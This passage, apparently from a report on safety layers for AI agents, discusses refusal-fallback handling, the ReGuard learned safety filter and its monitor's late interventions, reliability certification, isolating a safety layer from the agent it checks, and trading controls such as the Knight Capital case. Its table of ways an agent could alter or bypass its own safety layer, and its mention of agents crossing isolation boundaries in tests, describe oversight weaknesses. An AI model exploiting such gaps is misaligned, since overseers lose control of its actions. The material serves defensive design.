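Developers who build their own agents on Claude also have to turn on the handover, or they receive a refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request needs the setting, and that it is easy to leave out of code for retries or for continuing after a tool call. If several agents work together, only the one that receives the refusal switches models. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refused turn in the company's hosted agent service ends and the session becomes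 idle, which is the same situation that left the shop without a password.

The apps keep using the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, much as a traditional Simplex fallback stays in control. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

### Learning to recover

Pandya and colleagues propose a fallback that tries to bring the task to a safe result. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model that scores each action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. It applies the value function used in robot safety filters to an agent that receives information as text.

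The designer first defines failure by its outcome. For a shopping agent that must leave its user enough to live on, the failure margin is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living, and a negative margin means failure. A classifier that judges only the words "proceed to checkout" cannot detect this failure, because the words are the same whether or not the user can afford the purchase.

One of the paper's shopping tests shows why the filter has to look several steps ahead. The cart holds seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99, for a total of $469.89. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout.

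An unprotected Llama model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, in that order. Each removal brought the total closer to the budget. But after the third, the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, so no further removal could make the agent succeed. The best margin it could still reach at checkout had fallen from $18.54 to −$0.99. It ended with a cart worth $118.98. A monitor that checks only one step ahead would not have flagged the third removal.

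The agent does not have direct access to the state of the world. It has a latent state z, an internal summary of the text it has received and the actions it has taken. The latent safe set contains every such summary from which some course of action avoids failure permanently:

Ω* = {z : some policy keeps the decoded state outside F at all future times}

Here F is the failure set, and the decoded state is what the summary implies about the world. One summary may fit several real situations. For example, a shopping page may show the cart total but not a bill payment that is about to leave the user's account. A cautious filter would require every situation that fits the summary to be safe. Pandya and colleagues mention this filter but work with a single estimate to keep the explanation simple.

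The paper's formula also averages over the possible results of an action, while the Simplex rule covers every one of them. If an action leads to a margin of $10 nine times in ten and −$10 once in ten, the average is $8 and the action passes. The difference does not matter in the paper's driving test, where each steering action has only one result, but it would matter in a real shop.

### How the training works

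ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator:

1. The model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action.
2. The simulator carries out the action and returns the new failure margin.
3. The training program moves the action's score towards a target based on that margin and on the best score available afterwards.

The target is:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

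Here ℓ(s′) is the margin after the action, and z′ is the agent's summary at that point. Because the equation takes a minimum, a bad margin later in the task also lowers the scores of the actions that led to it. The constant γ, set at 0.99, lets standard learning methods solve the equation. It also gives distant failures slightly less weight, so the score can be too high when a failure is far off.

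The researchers started with a Llama model of about one billion parameters and trained a small set of added weights. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping. Llama 3 writes using a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Choosing freely among them to maximise safety would probably produce gibberish, so the researchers limited training to the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. In use, ReGuard combines its safety scores with the original model's probabilities to keep the text readable.

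ReGuard uses one network as both the monitor and the fallback. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, ReGuard lets it through. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

### Results in three simulations

The driving test uses a simple car that moves at constant speed past two fixed obstacles. At each step it can steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first comparison, each system steered the car all the way:

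| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
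| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the filter that was given the exact position, which is impressive for a small model working from text. The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones might do better.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, so it rarely intervened unnecessarily. But it flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates what the fallback can do. For a safety layer, this error is worse than unnecessary intervention because the fallback may take over too late.

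In the second comparison, an agent drove a car and a guardrail intervened only when its monitor predicted danger. The researchers tested the same copy of ReGuard on three Llama models of different sizes and compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier they retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the fewest failures, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted one. With LlamaGuard, the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail.

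They then gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy, which had succeeded 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. The success rate still did not improve much. LlamaGuard detected an imminent crash but not a position from which a crash had become unavoidable, so it handed over control too late, like a decision module that lets the cart get too close to the wall to brake in time.

The shopping test covered eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget in seven, and the untrained Llama models did so in four or five. GPT-4o's result suggests that a general-purpose model can sometimes recover well without special training, though eight carts are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

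In the third simulation, ReGuard advised a driver, played by another language model, instead of steering. When ReGuard gave advice only in danger, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of trips still ended in failure. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

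### The cost of a learned fallback

ReGuard omits the part of Simplex that engineers can verify. It uses the same scores from its network to approve actions and to choose recovery actions, so if the network scores a situation wrongly, ReGuard may approve a dangerous action and then choose a bad recovery. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, it has no separate decision module to catch such mistakes. Its network is small for a language model, but with a billion parameters it is still far too large for a person to check.

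Simple fallbacks may also work in the situations that the paper tests. For the shopping cart, a program could remove the most expensive item each time. This leaves the lowest possible total after any number of removals, so the program will meet the budget if removing items can achieve that. Anyone can check this argument. The program would still have to read the prices correctly, however, and it might remove the item the user most wanted. A real payment service could also reject any purchase above $50. A real car, unlike the simulated one, can brake, and engineers know how to verify a braking controller.

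A learned fallback would be more valuable where no short rule exists, for example when an agent is partway through moving a company's records to a new system. But ReGuard needs a simulator that can reliably determine which outcomes are safe. Pandya and colleagues name this as one of its main limits, since many agent tasks have no such simulator. Where one exists, developers may be able to use it to check a learned model's recovery plans directly, as Black-Box Simplex does.

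*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead uses data on how agents behave to estimate how an agent's tools and surroundings respond, then calculates an upper limit on the risk of irreversible harm. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence for every controller that the filter admits. The researchers built one filter from a scripted agent's logs and tested it with that agent and three language models. This restores a formal guarantee, though a statistical one that presumably depends on the logs resembling the situations the agent will meet.

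Pandya and colleagues give one other limit, which is that ReGuard learns a single fixed definition of failure. A shop that changed its rules might have to retrain it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a single filter that takes its rules in ordinary language and performed about as well as filters trained for one rule each. It also handled some rules that were not in its training, but only if they were of a familiar type, such as avoiding an obstacle. It does not guarantee that the robot will obey any rule.

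## Independence and certification

An unchecked safety layer is no more trustworthy than any other unverified program. In a factory, the check leads to a certificate that includes a limit on how often the safety function may fail dangerously. Engineers can justify such a limit for a chain of scanners and relays, and can partly justify one for a software agent's safety layer, but nobody yet knows how to justify one for a general-purpose language model.

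### What a robot certificate rests on

A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to act. In the packing cell, for example, a relay's contacts might weld together, so the relay can no longer cut the power. The failure itself harms no one, but the next person who steps into the cell has no protection.

ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The stop function of an industrial robot typically has to reach PL d or SIL 2. For a function in frequent use, both levels mean between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The upper limit is one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation.

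The evidence for the packing cell would include the following:

1. A written function. It states the trigger, the action and the time allowed, for example: "When anything enters the floor zone, remove torque from every joint within 0.1 seconds, and keep it off until someone presses the reset button outside the cell."
2. Separate channels. The scanner sends its signal along two lines to two processors, and either processor can remove the torque.
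3. Self-diagnosis. The processors compare their results and regularly test their own outputs. If they find a fault, they stop the arm.
4. Failure data. The makers of the components supply figures for how often each one fails dangerously.
5. An outside assessor. Someone who did not design the function checks the calculations and tests.

A relay maker can obtain failure data quickly by switching a batch of relays on and off until a tenth of them have failed dangerously. Suppose this takes a million operations. At one operation a second, the test lasts less than 12 days. If the relay in the cell switches 50,000 times a year, the standard's formula gives the mean time before it fails dangerously:

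1,000,000 / (0.1 × 50,000) = 200 years

This works because the relay wears out through use, so a fast test can replace decades of normal operation.

The two channels can be much more reliable together than either is alone. Suppose each fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is ten times too often for PL d. A daily self-test finds any failed channel and stops the arm, so the function is lost only if the second channel fails before the test has found the first failure. With failure rate λ and test interval T, this happens at a rate of about:

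λ²T = (10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

But an overheated cabinet or a power surge can disable both channels at once. If 2% of each channel's failures have a shared cause of this kind, they add:

0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The function still meets PL d, but shared causes of failure now account for almost all of the remaining risk. Separating the channels better would reduce that risk, while testing every hour instead of every day would hardly change it. ISO 13849 therefore requires designers of two-channel systems to guard against shared causes, for example by running cables along different routes.

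These calculations cover random hardware failures. Two copies of the same software contain the same design mistakes, and batch testing cannot show how often those mistakes will cause failures. For software, IEC 61508 instead recommends development practices that become stricter as the SIL rises. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it astonishing that users of the standard still do not agree on what following these practices proves about a system's reliability. The figure on a robot's certificate is therefore better supported for the relays than for the software that controls them, although it helps that this software is small and seldom changes.

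### How much testing a failure rate needs

An assessor could ignore how a system works and simply run it for a long time. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the assessor needs a test so long that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

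For a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, this requires about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 4.7 million hours if the system fails once.

| Target | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 or PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 or PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 |

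Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone who is confident that it will last another million hours must have been nearly as confident before the test began.

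Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive as a program improves. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the mean time between failures grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and the rare ones can take a long time to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

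The relay maker's shortcut does not work for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs and does not wear out. But software is easy to copy, so a company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent collects 3 million hours of operation in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. The limit is then how far the test can be trusted. For the refund agent, simulated customers would have to behave like real ones, and a program would have to judge every refund correctly. If that program cannot recognise a certain kind of fraud, more tests will not reveal that fraud.

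An hourly rate is also an awkward measure for an agent. A limit of 10⁻⁶ failures an hour would allow one wrong refund in 18 billion for an agent that pays five refunds a second, but one in a million for an agent that pays one an hour. A limit per refund makes more sense. The same formula applies, so 30,000 correct refunds in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong.

### Why an agent's conditions change

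All these figures assume that the system and its inputs stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to its environment, and that nobody can calculate it for one environment from tests in another. The scanner in the packing cell meets this condition fairly well, because it keeps detecting people and pallets on the same floor whatever the arm is doing.

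A language model's environment includes its prompt, the text it receives. The shop changes this text whenever it edits the agent's instructions or adds a tool, and customers change it with every message. Testing the agent on complaints about lamps may reveal little about how it will handle a recall of baby seats. Even a small change in wording can change the agent's behavior, and there is no established way to measure how far a new prompt is from those in the test.

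A model update replaces the program, so the earlier operating hours no longer count directly. The supplier's record with previous updates provides limited evidence. If ten earlier updates all met the reliability target and the operator knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. They consider this optimistic because it assumes that all the updates are alike. An update that fixes one fault may introduce a worse one.

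An adversary can make a rare failure common. Suppose one message in a million makes the agent pay a false claim. If ordinary customers send 100 messages an hour, this happens about once in 10,000 hours, and a long test might easily miss it. A fraudster who discovers the wording can send it 100 times an hour, which raises the failure rate by a factor of a million without any change to the model.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, propose a way to assess learned systems despite their unpredictability. They would treat a learned model's errors as random failures and reserve part of the permitted failure rate for them. An assessor would then examine the model, check that the training data represent the real conditions, and calculate the error probability with suitable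 margins.

The worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement and assumes that the measurements follow a known statistical distribution. This approach could suit a camera that inspects identical parts under fixed lighting, but not an agent that reads messages from strangers, because nobody knows the distribution of those messages and some senders will change their messages to exploit the agent's errors.

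An assessor can still examine a safety layer that doesn't use a model. A daily refund cap depends on only two numbers, the total so far and the new amount, so the assessor can work through every possible case. The result remains valid after the shop rewrites the prompt or changes the model, just as the Simplex proof remains valid when the planner changes.

### Certifying the mechanism and certifying the policy

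The mechanism is the code that checks requests and can block them, and the policy is the set of rules it applies. An assessor can show that the mechanism works without showing that the policy is good.

Proofs about mechanisms have improved considerably. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no example at the time. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and devices. The proof establishes that seL4's C code meets its specification. Later proofs establish isolation, which means that one program cannot read or change another's memory without permission, provided the developer configures the kernel correctly.

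Cedar is a language from Amazon for writing access rules, such as who may issue a refund and under what conditions. Its developers have proved, for example, that in a mathematical model of the language, a request fails unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. To check that the program customers use matches the model, they run both on millions of random inputs and compare the answers. The proofs cover the model directly, so the evidence for the program comes partly from this testing.

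Every proof of this kind has assumptions. The seL4 proofs, for instance, assume that the processor works as its manufacturer describes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which may differ from the real product.

A larger gap lies between the rules and the harm they are supposed to prevent. Suppose the shop writes a Cedar rule that permits a refund if the amount is no higher than the price in the order record. The record stores prices in cents, so the €40 lamp has a price of 4000, but the agent's request gives the amount in euros. If the agent requests €400, Cedar permits the refund because 400 is less than 4000. Every proof still holds, because the kernel has kept the programs apart and Cedar has applied the rule as written.

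A logic solver can also help people examine the rules by comparing two versions of a policy and finding a request that only one permits, which is useful when someone edits a rule by mistake. But the solver needs a correct version to compare against, and it has no information about what the shop's customers need or how a fraudster might behave.

An assessor could certify a narrow function of the refund layer on much the same basis as the robot's stop. The function might be written as "never release more than €1,000 a day." The shop's bank could apply its own cap as a separate channel. For self-diagnosis, the layer could request an excessive refund to a test account every hour and raise an alarm if the payment goes through. Ordinary hardware failure data would be available for the computers. The certificate would cover refunds but not emails, and it would not show that €1,000 is the right limit.

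### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Aviation's accident record suggests that the policy deserves more attention than the mechanism. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on long experience with aircraft and other critical systems, and divides the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards and write safety requirements. They then check that the requirements cover every hazard, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and present the argument in an assurance case.

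According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software meets its safety requirements, even though the usual verification methods are fairly ordinary, mainly code review, automated analysis and testing. They trace the failures of modern aircraft to the fifth step, in which engineers check the requirements against the hazards, and sometimes to mistakes in earlier steps. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor, a fault that the requirements had not adequately addressed.

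Aircraft software also has advantages that an agent lacks. It changes slowly, trained pilots use it, and it has a fixed job. Regulators certify it only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that machine learning makes the specification and verification steps difficult, because nobody understands in detail how the model works. The first five steps fall to application developers, since the makers of a general-purpose model have no fixed use to analyse.

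Their main technical recommendation is to add guards, their term for small, thoroughly verified safety layers. Guards suit tasks where a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. A reactor's protection system, for example, can keep the core within safe limits using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling every detail of the core. The refund layer's running total works similarly, but there is no such measurement for the agent's emails.

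They also recommend a second, independently developed system as a possible check on the first. They think this probably makes the whole safer, but nobody can calculate by how much, so it adds less to confidence. The same problem applies to He and Yu's panel of AI reviewers. The panel's low error rate in tests is useful evidence, but it does not justify multiplying the reviewers' separate error rates as if their errors were independent.

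In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby examined safety frameworks from AI companies and governments and found no mention of guards or similar architectures. The frameworks relied on methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on further training to correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such tests give very low confidence, and compare relying on the model's own training to a fox guarding the henhouse. They are less dismissive of "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier, but they think it covers only three of the eight steps, leaving out hazard analysis and the checking of requirements, among others.

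Their paper reports no experiments on AI systems, so it cannot show how well guards would work for agents. But it makes a strong case for separating how often any layer may fail from how confident the assessor is in that figure. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. That may be good enough for a refund cap, but not for a system that could kill many people.

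### What the standards say about AI

Table A.2 in part 3 of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) rates techniques for designing the architecture of safety-related software, and people often quote its entry on artificial intelligence as a ban. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the entry as advice against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, for reasons that include the need for software to be simple, predictable and verifiable.

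However, the entry reads "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", and Braband and Schäbe interpret it as covering only AI that responds to a fault in the control system, for example by working out a correction while the machine is running. The next entry in the table, on systems that rearrange themselves after a fault, supports this view. The technique is rated "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4, and *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A designer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

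The narrower reading fits the wording better, but a learned safety function would still have to meet the standard's other requirements, including predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify. The entry also does not rule out a learned policy in the packing cell, since the policy is not part of the safety function.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The packing cell, with its AI planner, is an example of the second. The document is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Ladkin (2024) comments in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that it remains an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical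 systems.

A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, the page for the first part from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for the same three uses, which should be applied together with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the document will also cover how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

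iTeh's *Railway Applications* describes a 2026 draft amendment to the railway engineers' rules. The amendment would clarify that the table containing their AI entry is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which will apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned person detector that triggers the robot's stop could fall into this category, although it is unclear whether the wording covers a network that does not learn after it is sold. A learned policy that only moves the arm performs no safety function, so this rule would not apply to it. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep machine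 learning out of the safety layer.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) may be a poor fit for machine learning. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that a table of recommended measures for each SIL can hardly work for it. It proposes that developers instead argue, case by case, that their chosen measures are sufficient. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, also calls for alternative safety arguments, because the usual methods of building AI differ so much from those in the standards. It adds that engineers have no generally agreed norms of good practice for AI safety yet. An individual argument can account for an unusual system, but its quality depends heavily on who writes and reviews it.

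All of these documents concern machines, vehicles or industrial systems. A shop could use their methods to have an assessor examine its refund layer, but it would have no standard to certify the layer against.

### Keeping the layer out of the agent's reach

A certificate also assumes that the planner cannot interfere with the safety function. In the packing cell, the wiring gives the policy no access to the safety relay. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this separation because it makes a system easier to validate as well as safer. They suggest putting different functions on separate hardware and making safety monitors as independent of the main controls as possible.

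An agent and its safety layer often share much more. Both may run in the same cloud account, under the same administrators. The agent may even maintain servers, including the one its safety layer runs on. The table lists some links that an assessor would have to look for.

| What they share | How the layer can fail | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | The agent has administrator rights and changes the layer's settings | Run the layer where the agent has no account |
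| Credentials | The agent's account for repairing the website can also edit the refund rules | Use a separate account for the rules, with a person's approval for each change |
| Network | A wrong setting lets requests reach the payment service directly | Make the payment service reject requests without the layer's key |
| Language model | The agent and the reviewing model misread the same message | Use a fixed rule where one is possible |
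| Updates | One faulty update affects both programs | Update and test them separately |

Even a rare shared cause of failure can matter more than the layer's accuracy. Suppose the agent makes 100 harmful requests a year and the layer misses one in 1,000. If the agent and the layer fail independently, about 0.1 harmful requests a year are expected to get through. But if 2% of the requests come from a cause that also disables the layer, such as a stolen administrator password, the expected number rises to about 2.1. Cutting the layer's miss rate tenfold would reduce this only to about 2.0. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, as with the two channels in the packing cell.

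Using a different language model for the review does not guarantee independence. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A vague complaint that misleads the refund agent is more likely than an ordinary one to mislead its reviewer too.

Sharing a computer can be acceptable, because a kernel such as seL4 can keep two programs on the same processor apart, with a proof to support the separation. Most agents run on ordinary operating systems, which are far too large for a complete proof of this kind. Separate machines and accounts are more practical for a shop, although someone still has to configure them correctly.

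In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had crossed intended isolation boundaries during tests. An assessor should therefore require specific evidence of the separation. For the refund agent, this would mean checking every permission the agent holds and trying, from the agent's own account, to change the layer or reach the payment service without going through it. The shop would have to repeat these checks whenever it gave the agent a new tool, because the tool may open a new route.

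## Pre-trade controls in automated trading

US stockbrokers have had to put a safety layer beneath their trading programs since 2011, although no standard requires an online shop to do the same for its refund agent. Trading programs can send more than 1,000 orders a second, too many for a person to approve each one, so simpler software checks the orders before they reach an exchange. Because everything involved is digital, trading is a useful test of whether the robot design works in software alone.

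### The checks on each order

A broker sends orders to an exchange under its own identifier and is legally responsible for them. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange with no checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the danger. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

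Under the rule, the broker's computers must reject an order if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is unreasonable, for example because someone has entered 2 shares at $2,000 instead of 2,000 shares at $2;
- it appears to duplicate an earlier order.

The controls must also block orders for securities that the customer may not trade. A $10 million credit limit would cut off the faulty program in the example after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds.

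The credit limit works much like the shop's daily refund cap, except that an order does not always lead to a trade. The SEC wants brokers to count each order against the limit when it enters the market, because a fast program can have a huge number of orders outstanding before anyone adds up the trades. But some strategies cancel most of their orders, so brokers may discount outstanding orders based on how likely they are to execute. This weakens the guarantee, because if a broker assumes that one order in ten will execute, a $1 million limit lets through $10 million of orders, and a sudden price move could cause all of them to execute. The SEC therefore expects brokers to keep checking the models behind their discounts.

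A customer may also trade on several exchanges at once. A broker can split a $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it may not then raise the limit at one exchange to use credit left over at another. Some of the customer's credit goes unused, but the total stays within the limit even if the five checks never share data.

Duplicate orders are harder to define, since a customer may want to buy the same number of shares twice. Brokers raised this objection before the SEC adopted the rule, but the SEC kept the requirement and let each broker choose its own test that takes into account how the customer usually trades.

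### Why the broker must control the checks

The rule puts the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had relied only on their customers' assurances that the customers had suitable checks. The SEC objected that these customers would be policing themselves while the broker bore the immediate financial risk of their orders.

A broker may buy its checking software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The one exception is that a customer who is also a registered broker and knows the final investor better can take over certain regulatory checks, such as watching for fraud, under a written contract. The first broker keeps the credit, price, size and duplicate checks and remains responsible for those the customer takes over. The first broker must also review all its controls at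 least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges have their own stops, which apply to everyone. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes a price band for individual stocks, set around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50 and the band is 5%, no trade can take place below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The width of the band depends on the stock and its price.

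The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast a price can change but not how far. A stock that lost 4% every five minutes would stay inside a 5% band and be down almost 40% after an hour.

The market-wide halts use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and compare it with the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
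| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. Exchanges and trading firms examined the four halts for the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

During a halt, exchanges stop matching buyers with sellers. Most still accept new orders and cancellations, and the orders wait in a queue. Each stock then reopens with an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders. In March 2020, every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

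An exchange can maintain a trading halt even if every trading program malfunctions. The halt stops disorderly trading, but investors still bear the financial risk of the assets they hold, and the news that alarmed them may get worse while they are unable to sell.

A trading halt also has to cover related markets. CME, where futures on the index trade, halted trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the reporting system after the halts began.

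### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a mistake in a software update cost the firm more than $460 million.

A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

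A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded this, but SMARS did not receive the information. While SMARS was still trading, staff searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

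In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS but had no adequate check on the orders that SMARS itself created. A price limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had taken place. It raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

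The market access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, might have prompted them to, but Knight fixed only that problem. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

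### What a working limit would have saved

Spread over the 45 minutes, Knight's loss was:

$460 million / 2,700 seconds ≈ $170,000 per second

This is only an average, and some of the loss probably came later, when Knight got rid of the shares. The unwanted positions grew much faster than the loss, by about $2.5 million a second on average, and totalled $6.65 billion at the end. At that rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in 0.8 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and 7% of $2 million is about $140,000.

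A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher, because Knight traded so much on an ordinary day. If the limit had been $500 million, SMARS would have reached it after about three and a half minutes, and a 7% loss would have come to $35 million, less than a tenth of the actual loss. Like the cap in the exposure example, this limit would have worked even if nobody had found the fault.

The rule's capital limit bounds the size of a position but does not always bound the loss. A firm that buys shares can lose no more than it paid for them, but a short position can lose more than its original value because the price of buying the shares back has no upper limit.

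A check on quantities would have worked better. It would apply the refund cap's rule to shares, blocking any order that would take SMARS past the number the customer had asked for. Shares in pending orders would count too. The customer's order sets the limit, so the check needs no estimate of how much Knight can afford to lose. Power Peg's counter had done a similar job, but it was part of the program it was meant to restrain, and Knight accidentally disabled it while changing that program. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave SMARS with those that enter it. A separate program at the exit could do this, and it would have kept working when Power Peg started running again.

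### Why trading suits this design

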